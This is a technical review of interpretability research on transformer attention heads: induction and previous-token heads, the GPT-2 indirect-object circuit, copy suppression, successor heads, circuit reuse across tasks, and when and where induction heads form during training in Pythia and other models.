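### The abrupt appearance of the previous-token head

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) isolated the previous-token head, which they call a copy head. They trained a single attention layer on random tokens to output, at each position, the token before it. Their Bayesian theory starts from a probability distribution over the network's weights and calculates which attention pattern is most probable after training on $P$ sequences. The possible patterns reduce to a mixture of uniform attention and attention to the previous token.

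With softmax attention, the calculation gives a landscape with two valleys, one at uniform attention and one close to perfect copying. More data deepens the copying valley. At about 300 training sequences, in their main example, it becomes the deeper of the two, and the most probable pattern jumps from one to the other. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition. For a context of $L$ tokens, the amount of data required scales as

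$$P^* \sim L \ln^2 L$$

so going from 25 to 50 tokens roughly triples it. With linear attention, which has no softmax, the theory predicts that the layer first learns to attend uniformly and then shifts gradually towards copying.

Lavie and colleagues tested both predictions on networks trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, and with a noisy form of gradient descent that samples from the Bayesian distribution. The theory closely matched the attention patterns and predicted where the transition would occur for different context lengths and vocabulary sizes. The theory assumes a very wide network and strong regularisation, and the setup has only one layer and no structure in the tokens.

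The jump appears across networks trained on increasing amounts of data, whereas the phase change in language models occurs during a single training run. Lavie and colleagues argue that a first-order transition gives no warning, but there may be warning within a run, since $\beta$ and $\delta$ grow steadily throughout the plateau in the theory of Gibson and colleagues. The previous-token head alone is unlikely to account for every abrupt change. When Singh and colleagues clamped networks to attend perfectly to the previous token from the start, the networks still went through much the same plateau and drop.

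### How far the ideal predictor goes

These theories of training describe particular parts of small networks, whereas a theory of the best possible prediction needs assumptions only about the data. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) calculated how an ideal Bayesian predictor would behave if it knew the process that generated the chains but not the transition table behind each sequence. They used this predictor to forecast how trained transformers would behave in unfamiliar situations.

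In one test, each of 64 tokens stood for a pair of states from two independent chains, and the researchers shuffled the tokens' labels after training. They calculated that the ideal predictor would then do 2.237 bits per token worse than a predictor that knew the true probabilities. The transformer did 2.309 bits worse. When they replaced both chains' transition tables partway through a sequence, they predicted an extra loss of 0.345 bits and measured 0.350. They also predicted when copying an earlier continuation would help. On one type of chain, using the order of earlier tokens improved the ideal predictor's performance by 0.262 bits and the transformer's by 0.263, and neither improved when the tokens were independent.

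Two layers were not enough when the assignment of labels to pairs was hidden and changed with every sequence. Two-layer networks lost about 0.14 bits per token after 1,024 tokens, no better than a predictor that ignored the pairs, while the ideal predictor lost 0.038. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040.

Such forecasts describe what a network predicts but not which circuit produces the prediction, and a task vector can sometimes replace an induction head. They also require knowing the distribution that generates the data. Researchers choose this distribution when they train on Markov chains, so they can separate a network's errors from the unavoidable uncertainty of the data. The distribution of natural language is unknown, so researchers cannot compare a language model's induction heads with an exact optimum.

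## GPT-2 and the search for other recurring motifs

Researchers can look for induction heads by scoring any head on repeated random tokens, or by training a small network on a task that induction solves. They have no such tests for a motif that nobody has described yet. To find a new motif, they can pick something that a trained model does well, trace which components produce it, and check whether those components also appear in other tasks and models. Much of this work has used GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in four sizes in 2019.

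### Tracing a behaviour back from the output

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, identifies indirect objects. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. This difference averaged 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

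Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model. The figure is probably lower because the correct name had to score higher than every other token, not just the other name.

Ordinary patching shows that a head matters, but not whether it affects the prediction directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. For each sentence, they made an altered version with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but left no correct answer. To test whether head A influences the queries of a later head B, they ran the model four times:

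1. They ran it on the altered sentence and saved all activity.
2. They did the same with the original sentence.
3. They ran the original again, but gave head A its output from the altered sentence and held every other head at its original output. They recorded the query that head B would now compute.
4. They ran the original once more, gave head B the recorded query, and let everything after it recompute.

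If the logit difference falls in the last run, the model relies on the path from A to B's queries. Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks any route through another head. The procedure also works for keys, values, and the final state of the residual stream. When applied to that final state, it measures a head's direct effect on the prediction.

Wang and colleagues began with the final state and found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that strongly favoured the correct name. They then looked for the heads that influenced those three, and kept working backwards.

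### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

The resulting circuit finds the name that occurs twice, directs attention away from it, and copies the name that remains.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
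| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Attend from the final "to" to the second "John", and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend from the final "to" to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

The backup heads came to light when the researchers removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

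To test the whole circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the altered sentences. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so this result can't show that a circuit is complete. A stricter test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model and check that performance falls equally in both. The circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that left the circuit's and the model's logit differences as much as 3.09 apart. The account also leaves out the MLP layers, although the model failed the task when the researchers removed all of them except the first.

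Under the proposed algorithm, the model relies on finding the repeated name, so repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, it did so only 0.4 per cent of the time.

### Induction heads as pointers

The induction heads have an unfamiliar role in this circuit. Two of the four clearly passed the usual test on repeated random tokens, but in the example, copying would produce the useless prediction "went". The S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John".

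Wang and colleagues showed this by patching in the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads from other sentences. Patching from sentences that changed the position information reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions had less than 8 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.

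The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the position of the first "John" and the identity of the repeated name. The researchers reversed or scrambled each signal separately and found that

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $T$ is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for a reversed one. Position therefore has more than twice the influence of identity. Reversing both signals makes the model prefer "John" about as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

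Path patching also showed that the induction heads' keys depended on two previous-token heads, while no earlier head had a significant effect through their queries. At least on this task, GPT-2 small used K-composition rather than the pointer-arithmetic circuit that its architecture also allows. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the induction heads encode a position. But their result shows that although the standard definition's test on random tokens can identify the same kind of head in many models, the rest of the network may use that head's output for something other than copying the next token.

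### The same heads in a second task

A circuit for one kind of sentence is of limited use if every task has its own circuit. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 medium. They first found all the components of GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit in this larger model, although the negative head behaved differently. The negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name, while the one in GPT-2 medium attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit, which helps the model predict the correct name.

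In the second task, Colored Objects, the prompt gives a solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always named one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time.

Path patching revealed a similar circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. Between these steps, "content gatherer" heads direct the mover heads' attention to the right tokens, whereas the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object task direct it away from the wrong ones. The two circuits shared 25 of their 32 heads, or 78 per cent. Of the other seven, four were important only for indirect objects and three only for colours.

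Merullo and colleagues then tried to repair the colour circuit. The three inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent with no new errors. Accuracy was 81.5 per cent when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1 per cent with only the negative head changed.

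The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had to know the answer to choose the wrong colours. The negative head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so directing it at the wrong colours nearly supplies the answer. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. They attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit, and their average direct contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. The inhibition heads therefore seem to act on the mover heads in the same way in both tasks.

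The overlap also depends on the choice of task. Merullo and colleagues picked Colored Objects because it seemed to require a similar strategy. For two less similar tasks, completing a later year and naming a country's capital, only 17 to 25 per cent of the circuit's components also belonged to the earlier circuits. This contrast is partly an artefact, because about half the components in these two circuits were MLP layers, while the earlier circuits contained only heads. Among heads alone, three or four out of nine overlap for the years task and four out of seven for the capitals task.

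The two main tasks shared fewer individual heads in larger models. Among the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, several of the indirect-object heads in XL also copied names or colours when the researchers tested them on both tasks. This suggests that a larger model may reuse a type of head without reusing the same head. All these comparisons are within one family of models, and none covers networks that differ only in their random seed.

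### Copy suppression

The negative name movers were puzzling because they made the correct answer less likely. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained one of them, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), by studying it on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. If earlier components predict a token that is already in the context, the head attends to that token and suppresses it. When name movers predict "Mary", the head suppresses it in the same way, even though it is the right answer.

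The researchers used the head's weights to test both of its halves. For 84.7 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most when the head attended to it. When the query was the direction that predicts a given token, that token received the highest attention score in 95.7 per cent of cases.

They then measured how much of the head's behaviour the rule covers. They kept the head's output only from tokens that the model was already predicting strongly, and only the part that lowered the logit of the attended token. Everything else they removed or replaced with an average. The share of the effect that the rule explains is

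$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{rule}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

where $D$ measures how far the model's predictions move from normal (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), first with only the rule left in place and then with the head's whole direct effect ablated. The result was 76.9 per cent over a broad sample of web text. This is much stronger support for a general role than success on one template.

Copy suppression also accounts for some self-repair. If researchers remove the name movers, "Mary" becomes a weaker prediction, so the negative heads have less to suppress. This reduced suppression explained 39 per cent of the compensation by later heads in the indirect-object task. The backup heads work in another way, which the researchers only partly understood.

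McDougall and colleagues also found signs of the motif in other models. Their weight test identified two of the three most negative heads in GPT-2 medium, and they saw weaker copy suppression in Pythia, a separate family of models. Across models, heads that suppressed names also tended to lower the logit of the repeated token on random sequences. Olsson and colleagues may have seen the same kind of head in their larger models, where some heads attended to the right token but made it less likely. The full analysis covers only one head in GPT-2 small, and it is still unclear why such heads form.

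### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, described heads that move one step along a familiar sequence, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from "first" to "second". The test multiplies out the path from an input token $t$ through one head to the logits:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

Here $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP layer. A head passes for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. The test tokens include numbers, days, months and letters, and a head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of them. A head that ranked tokens at random would pass about one time in seven for days and far less often for the numbers up to 200.

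The researchers found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. This is a wider range than for copy suppression, and they used the same test in every model. But the test examines only the OV circuit, which determines what a head would do if it attended to "Monday", not when it attends to that word.

"Successor Heads" examines one head in Pythia-1.4B in more detail. It decomposes the head's input into a small number of active directions, including ten that correspond to the last digit of a number. The direction for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "twelve", but also in "February" and "second". Subtracting the direction for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head favour "eighth", the successor of "seventh". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and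 53 per cent for months. They worked much less well with smaller digits, because the head favours later items in general. They failed on days and letters.

On ordinary text, succession accounted for only 38 per cent of the head's total reduction in loss. The head also helped complete acronyms. A motif can therefore recur reliably in many models even if the heads that implement it also do other things.

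*Attention heads of large language models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects many more named types and sorts them by their role in solving a problem, such as recalling knowledge or reading the context. The names are not standardised. For example, a "negative head" in that review favours negative answers to yes-or-no questions, which has little to do with copy suppression. Function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt demonstrates, are another candidate motif.

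### Shared parts and specific parts

A component may appear in two circuits because the tasks share an algorithm, or because the model needs that component for almost every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) argue that earlier work on reuse, such as Merullo and colleagues', did not distinguish these cases. They studied five models of up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and science questions.

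They used two fast approximations to patching, EAP-IG and RelP, to score every component on 1,000 examples of each task. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10 per cent on at least half of the examples. The circuits were consistent when the components were whole heads and MLP layers. With EAP-IG, on a typical example, 88.6 per cent of the top components belonged to the task's circuit.

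To measure specificity, they compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the average damage from ablating the other five:

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B$$

Here $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$, in percentage points, when the researchers ablate task $B$'s circuit. If accuracy on addition drops 60 points when they ablate the addition circuit, and 58 points on average when they ablate the other tasks' circuits, the gap is 2 points. The average gap was only 0.7 points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP.

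Circuits of individual MLP neurons showed the opposite pattern. Their average gap was 29.4 points with EAP-IG, but the task's circuit covered only 3.9 per cent of the typical example's top neurons. Indirect object identification was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit did not affect accuracy. This is not very surprising, because the task depends on moving a name from one position to another, which only attention heads can do.

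In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of these heads was an attention sink, which gave the special token at the start of the text 7.9 times as much attention as the rest of the prompt. The other two attended to relevant parts of the prompt in every task.

Li and Subramani offer two explanations for such overlap. The first is that the method is poor at isolating what is specific to a task. A whole MLP layer supports so many computations that it will rank highly on almost any task, and removing it damages most of them. The second is that different tasks really do reuse the same components. Training may favour general operations, such as retrieving an item from the context, and the shared components would then be worth studying for their own sake.

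Both are probably true to some extent, but the first has strong support. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (components in both circuits divided by components in either). The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task. The attention sink also shows that something can appear in every circuit without explaining how the model adds numbers or finds a name.

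The challenge to Merullo and colleagues is weaker, because their 78 per cent figure covers only heads, while much of the overlap in the newer study comes from MLP layers. Merullo and colleagues also changed some of the shared heads and saw the expected effect on others, which is better evidence of a common mechanism than overlap alone.

### Counting motifs against random networks

Network science has a stricter definition of a motif, which goes back to work by Milo and colleagues in 2002. A motif is a small subgraph that occurs more often in a real network than in randomised versions of it. Researchers express the excess as

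$$z = \frac{N_{\text{real}} - \overline{N}_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

where $N_{\text{real}}$ is the count in the real network, and $\overline{N}_{\text{random}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{random}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts in the randomised ones. If a pattern occurs 30 times in the real network and 12 times on average in the randomised ones, with a standard deviation of 4, then $z$ is 4.5.

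A 2026 workshop paper, *A Path Already Walked*, sets out what such a test would require in a transformer. Researchers would have to specify the nodes, the rule for turning measured effects into connections, and the prompts. They would also need a suitable set of random networks for comparison (a null model) and some behaviour that the result should predict. The paper reports no experiments.

The choice of null model matters because information in a transformer flows only from earlier layers to later ones. When three heads in different layers are all connected to one another, the earliest must feed the other two, and the middle one must feed the last. If each connection could point either way at random, only six of the eight possible arrangements would have this feed-forward form, and the other two would be loops. A null model that ignored the order of layers would therefore make feed-forward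 triangles look unusually common in every transformer, trained or not. *A Path Already Walked* recommends a null model that preserves the order of layers, the density of connections and the number of connections at each node.

Counting shapes also could not distinguish the induction circuit from any other connected pair of heads, because as a graph it is just one connection between two heads. Researchers would have to label the connection as K-composition, or label the heads by what they do. But labelling the heads would partly assume the result, since a head can hardly pass the prefix-matching test without information about previous tokens.

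Most named transformer motifs do not appear to have passed a test of this kind. Researchers support copy suppression, successor heads and the indirect-object circuit with evidence from patching, ablation and weights, and they argue that these motifs recur because they find the same behaviour in other models. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the value expected for random matrices when they measured composition in their two-layer model. That baseline shows whether a single connection is unusually strong, but not whether a pattern of connections is unusually common.

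## Pythia and other open models: when and where induction heads form

Researchers cannot tell from a finished network such as GPT-2 when its induction heads formed, or whether a second training run would have put them somewhere else. To study these questions, they often use Pythia, a suite of open language models that Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI and her colleagues released in 2023.

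The Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They were trained on about 300 billion tokens of public text in a known order, at about 2.1 million tokens per step. Each has 154 checkpoints, saved at the start, after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Several of the smaller sizes also come in nine versions with different random seeds. Researchers can therefore compare networks that differ in little except size or seed.

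Pythia's checkpoints are sparse around the phase change, at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, which is hardly better than in the full-scale models of Olsson and colleagues. Pythia's main advantage is the number of comparable runs.

### When two circuits are the same

If head 2 in layer 4 of one model copies names, there is no reason to expect head 2 in that layer to do the same after retraining from another seed, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott asks what researchers could conclude about other networks from such a finding. He defines a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data, and proposes five ways in which circuits in two instances can correspond. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers generalise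 about cell types although no two brains are identical.

| Axis | What the two circuits share | The claim for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What they do | Heads in models of many sizes meet the same definition |
| Development | When they form in training | They form early, after similar amounts of text |
| Position | Their layer, or their relative depth | They sit at similar relative depths |
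| Relation | How they connect to other components | They work with a previous-token head |
| Configuration | Their place in the space of weights or activity | Untested, as far as Trott knew |

Trott considers a shared function the only strict requirement. The other axes can strengthen the case that two circuits are the same, or show how they differ. For example, the pointer-arithmetic circuit would match the usual induction circuit in function but not in relation, because its first head does something else.

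Function is also the best established of the five for induction heads, since researchers have applied much the same random-token test to many models. The claim about relation is partly true by definition, because an induction circuit includes a previous-token head. The random-token test doesn't check for that head, so researchers still have to trace the connection in each model.

### Agreement in timing

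Trott tried out the framework on previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Nine seeds of each size made 36 training runs, and Trott examined 16 checkpoints per run, mostly from the first 1,000 steps. On sentences from ten English stories, the score for a head was its average attention to the preceding token:

$$R = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} a_{i,\,i-1}$$

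where $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. In all four sizes, the highest score in the network began to rise at around 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. The scores of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99 over training, compared with 0.95 for two models of different sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared somewhat earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores.

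These correlations make the agreement look more precise than it is. Any two curves that stay low for most of the checkpoints and then rise will correlate strongly, and near the onset each checkpoint comes at about twice the step count of the one before. The results do show that previous-token attention reliably appears within a narrow part of a 143,000-step run. But Trott measured only attention and did not test whether the rest of the network used these heads.

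*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked induction heads and other components through training in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and successor heads at about the same time. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models' improvement at identifying indirect objects. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned this task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the same pace as the one with 160 million.

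Models trained from different seeds can also agree at one stage of training and differ at another, which a comparison of two finished networks would miss. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes how Fehlauer and colleagues compared the predictions of different Pythia seeds. The predictions became much more alike early in training, then diverged, and later slowly converged again, most clearly in the larger models.

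### Predicting the onset

The 2026 version of *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, by Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, suggests that the 2-billion-token figure depends largely on the training settings. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, varying the batch size (the number of sequences in each update) and the context length. They also included six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, bringing the total to 35 models. They excluded OLMo, another open family, because its first checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, probably too late to see induction heads form.

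For each model, they fitted three straight lines to the curve of the highest prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the onset. With batch size $B$ and context length $C$, the number of updates $U$ and tokens $N$ before the onset were approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad N = U B C = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts an onset after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it predicts about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. This is lower than the figure from Tigges and colleagues, perhaps partly because the formula predicts the very start of the rise. Doubling the batch size means about 23 per cent fewer updates but 55 per cent more tokens. The formula predicts the same onset for Pythia models of all sizes because they use the same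 batch size and context length.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers include the product $BC$, which varied greatly between models. In five stricter tests, which predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variance. That is still good for a formula based on two settings that researchers choose before training. In the six configurations where Aoyama and colleagues compared three seeds, the onset also varied little from seed to seed.

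Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads formed, whereas Trott found that larger models develop previous-token heads earlier. The two results are compatible because they concern different heads, and because the newer study's confidence interval includes the possibility that a model ten times larger forms induction heads after about a quarter fewer updates.

Models with a context of 16 tokens or fewer formed no induction heads, probably because such short passages contain few repeated token pairs. When Aoyama and colleagues changed the share of passages with repeated pairs but kept the batch size and context length fixed, the heads became stronger or weaker but did not start forming significantly earlier or later.

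A further experiment controlled two properties of the text: frequency, the share of tokens that had appeared before, and reliability, the share of those repeats followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four, A and E, have the same successor as before, so the reliability is 0.5. Across 60 two-layer models, reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed if the reliability was at least 0.3, but they never formed at a reliability of 0.1.

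In models trained on text from artificial Markov chains, repetition alone did not produce clear induction heads. When each token was otherwise independent of the one before it, no heads passed the prefix-matching test, even with very frequent and reliable repetition, though some other measures showed partial signs of induction.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* provides further evidence that no special batch of text triggers the change. The training samples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly across the run. The researchers also inserted influential samples from earlier or later in training into the window where the heads emerged, and these samples promoted the heads more than random ones did. This suggests that the network gradually accumulates what is required for the heads to form, even though the prefix-matching score rises abruptly.

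### Where the heads form

Layer position is much less consistent. In the smallest Pythia model, the strongest previous-token heads appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Across model sizes, Trott found that later layers attended less to the previous token, with some evidence that this attention peaked in the middle layers.

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, found even less consistency for induction heads. They trained a 12-layer, 127-million-parameter model three times from the same random layer weights, but with different token embeddings, tokenizers and data orders. Induction heads formed in 12 places across the three networks, and no two networks shared a place. Neither the architecture nor the layers' initial weights determined where the heads formed.

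These results concern exact heads. The claim that induction heads form at similar relative depths across models is weaker, but even it has exceptions. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed at different relative depths in their small and large models.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads without assigning them functions. They studied 26 configurations of GPT-style models, with 50 seeds for each configuration of two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each configuration of 12 layers. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another network, based on the cosine similarity of their attention patterns on 100 prompts. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth.

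In models with 8 or 12 layers, heads in the middle layers were the least consistent. Allowing heads to match across layers raised the consistency scores only slightly, so most of the inconsistency did not come from similar heads forming at different depths. Heads were also less consistent on longer prompts. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made heads in the deeper models considerably more consistent than training with Adam did, with almost no effect on the quality of predictions. How consistently a circuit recurs may therefore depend on training details that have little effect on performance.

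Bali and colleagues' measure is not well suited to induction heads, though. On a short prompt with few repeated tokens, an induction head has little to match, so its attention pattern reveals little about its function. A low score can show that two heads attend differently on ordinary prompts, but not that one network lacks induction. Bali and colleagues also found the residual stream more consistent than the heads, but measured its similarity differently, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

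### Different heads, the same algorithm

Heads can also change roles within a single training run. Tigges and colleagues found that one name mover in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model formed by about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head weakened towards the end of training as another head took over its role. Performance on the tasks remained stable.

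To find out whether the algorithm had changed, they returned to the indirect-object task. At each checkpoint, they identified the relevant heads by what they did and by whether removing them hurt performance. They then used path patching to measure three steps of the algorithm. Induction and duplicate-token heads inform the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers, which in turn produce the answer together with copy-suppression heads. The importance of a step was

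$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads in the proposed step}}{\text{effect of ablating all heads that could influence the same target}}$$

The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. They remained fairly stable after the circuit formed, even when individual heads changed roles. Models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

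This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist when the heads that implement it change, and it suggests that an explanation of a small Pythia model can apply to a larger one. But the match was not exact. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads, while larger models did, and larger models tended to have circuits with more components. The analysis also covers only one simple task in one family of models, and harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

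### Heads that descend from other heads

When separately trained networks form similar heads, something about the task or training must have led them to the same solution. Heads can also be similar because one is a copy of another. Kapl and colleagues studied this in models that gain layers during training.

The researchers started their grown model with four layers and repeatedly duplicated a block of four layers near the middle until it had 36, the same depth as an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model trained for comparison. After each duplication, the copied layers trained independently. They took the 12 heads with the highest final prefix-matching scores, the top 2 per cent, and traced each one back through the duplications.

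All 12 descended from four heads in the original four-layer network. Ten came from two heads that had high prefix-matching scores before the network first grew. The other two came from heads that initially scored low and developed induction behaviour later. Descendants of the same head were in layers separated by multiples of four, and the ordinary model showed no such pattern. The early duplications lowered the prefix-matching scores, but the scores soon recovered.

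Copying also made the model rely more on these heads. When Kapl and colleagues replaced the output of many induction heads with its average, few-shot performance fell more in the grown model than in the ordinary one. Predictions improve as a text goes on, and this improvement also shrank more in the grown model.

The 12 heads resemble copies of a duplicated gene, which can later evolve separately, so they should not count as 12 independent cases of the motif. Their regular positions also result from how the network grew, so they are not evidence that induction heads form in similar places in unrelated networks.

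### Transplanting an induction circuit

Fittschen and colleagues tested whether an induction circuit can be useful in a network where it did not form. They began with pre-pretraining, in which a model trains briefly on one body of text before its main training on another. Between the two stages, they kept the model's layers but replaced everything tied to its earlier vocabulary, namely the tokenizer, the token embeddings and the output matrix.

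After 10 million words of the main training, models pre-pretrained on English had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) up to 45 per cent lower than models without pre-pretraining, equivalent to a loss about 0.6 nats lower. German text reduced perplexity by 35 per cent and Turkish text by 37 per cent, so most of the benefit did not come from knowledge of English. Sequences of artificial brackets produced no induction heads and reduced perplexity by only 11 per cent.

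To find the source of the head start, the researchers copied parts of the English-trained model, the donor, into networks with random weights. They also replaced the same parts of the donor with random weights. After 30 million words of the main training, they measured how much of the donor's advantage each network had.

| Parts | Advantage when copied into a random network | Advantage left after randomising them in the donor |
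|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| The same two previous-token and four induction heads, without the first layer | 15% | 59% |

The transplant that recovered about 80 per cent of the head start was larger than a pair of heads, since it included the whole first layer and amounted to 7.7 per cent of the model's parameters. The six heads depended heavily on that layer, but the comparison with random heads shows that they also contributed substantially themselves.

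This is a stronger test of causation than observing that two changes happen at the same time, because the researchers installed the circuit before the main training and saw predictions improve sooner. They measured only perplexity, so the result does not show how much in-context learning depends on the circuit.

The head start also faded, mostly between about 15 and 30 million words into a 100-million-word run, as the ordinary model formed its own induction heads. After 300 million words, the English-trained donor's perplexity was only 0.8 per cent lower than the ordinary model's, which is within the variation between seeds. By then, the best model pre-pretrained on brackets was slightly ahead of both. An induction circuit is therefore an advantage only until other models form their own, as any model does with enough training on ordinary text.

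Three runs of the main training that inherited their circuit from the same donor had induction heads in nearly the same positions, while the three runs without a donor had no positions in common. A network's history can therefore affect where its induction heads are, even when it doesn't affect what they do.

### Building the circuit by hand

Fittschen and colleagues also built an induction circuit without copying the donor's weights. They measured statistical properties of the donor's circuit and modified random weights to have the same properties. After 30 million words, the median perplexity was 70.5 with the hand-built circuit, 70.9 with the full donor and 88.4 with neither. The head start therefore did not require knowledge of language stored in the donor.

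The construction also explains why the heads needed the first layer. The MLP in that layer writes nearly the same vector at every position, and the previous-token heads use this constant to produce queries and keys that hardly depend on the tokens. The model uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that grows with position. With constant queries and keys, the attention score depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between two tokens:

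$$\ell(\Delta) = \sum_p A_p \cos(\theta_p \Delta - \varphi_p)$$

Here $\theta_p$ is how far pair $p$ rotates per position, and $A_p$ and $\varphi_p$ depend on the head's weights. If $\varphi_p = \theta_p$, the cosine is greatest at a distance of 1, the previous token. The fastest pair rotates by one radian per position, so its cosine is 1 at the previous token and 0.54 one token earlier. On its own, this pair would peak again about six tokens before the previous token, so the construction combines eight pairs with different speeds. Slowly rotating pairs subtract an almost constant amount, which suppresses attention to more distant tokens.

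In the donor, disabling both previous-token heads reduced one induction head's prefix-matching score from 0.70 to 0.01. This induction head therefore depends on previous-token heads, as induction heads usually do, as well as performing the usual function. The detailed analysis covers one design, which uses rotary embeddings, and models that represent position differently may need another mechanism.

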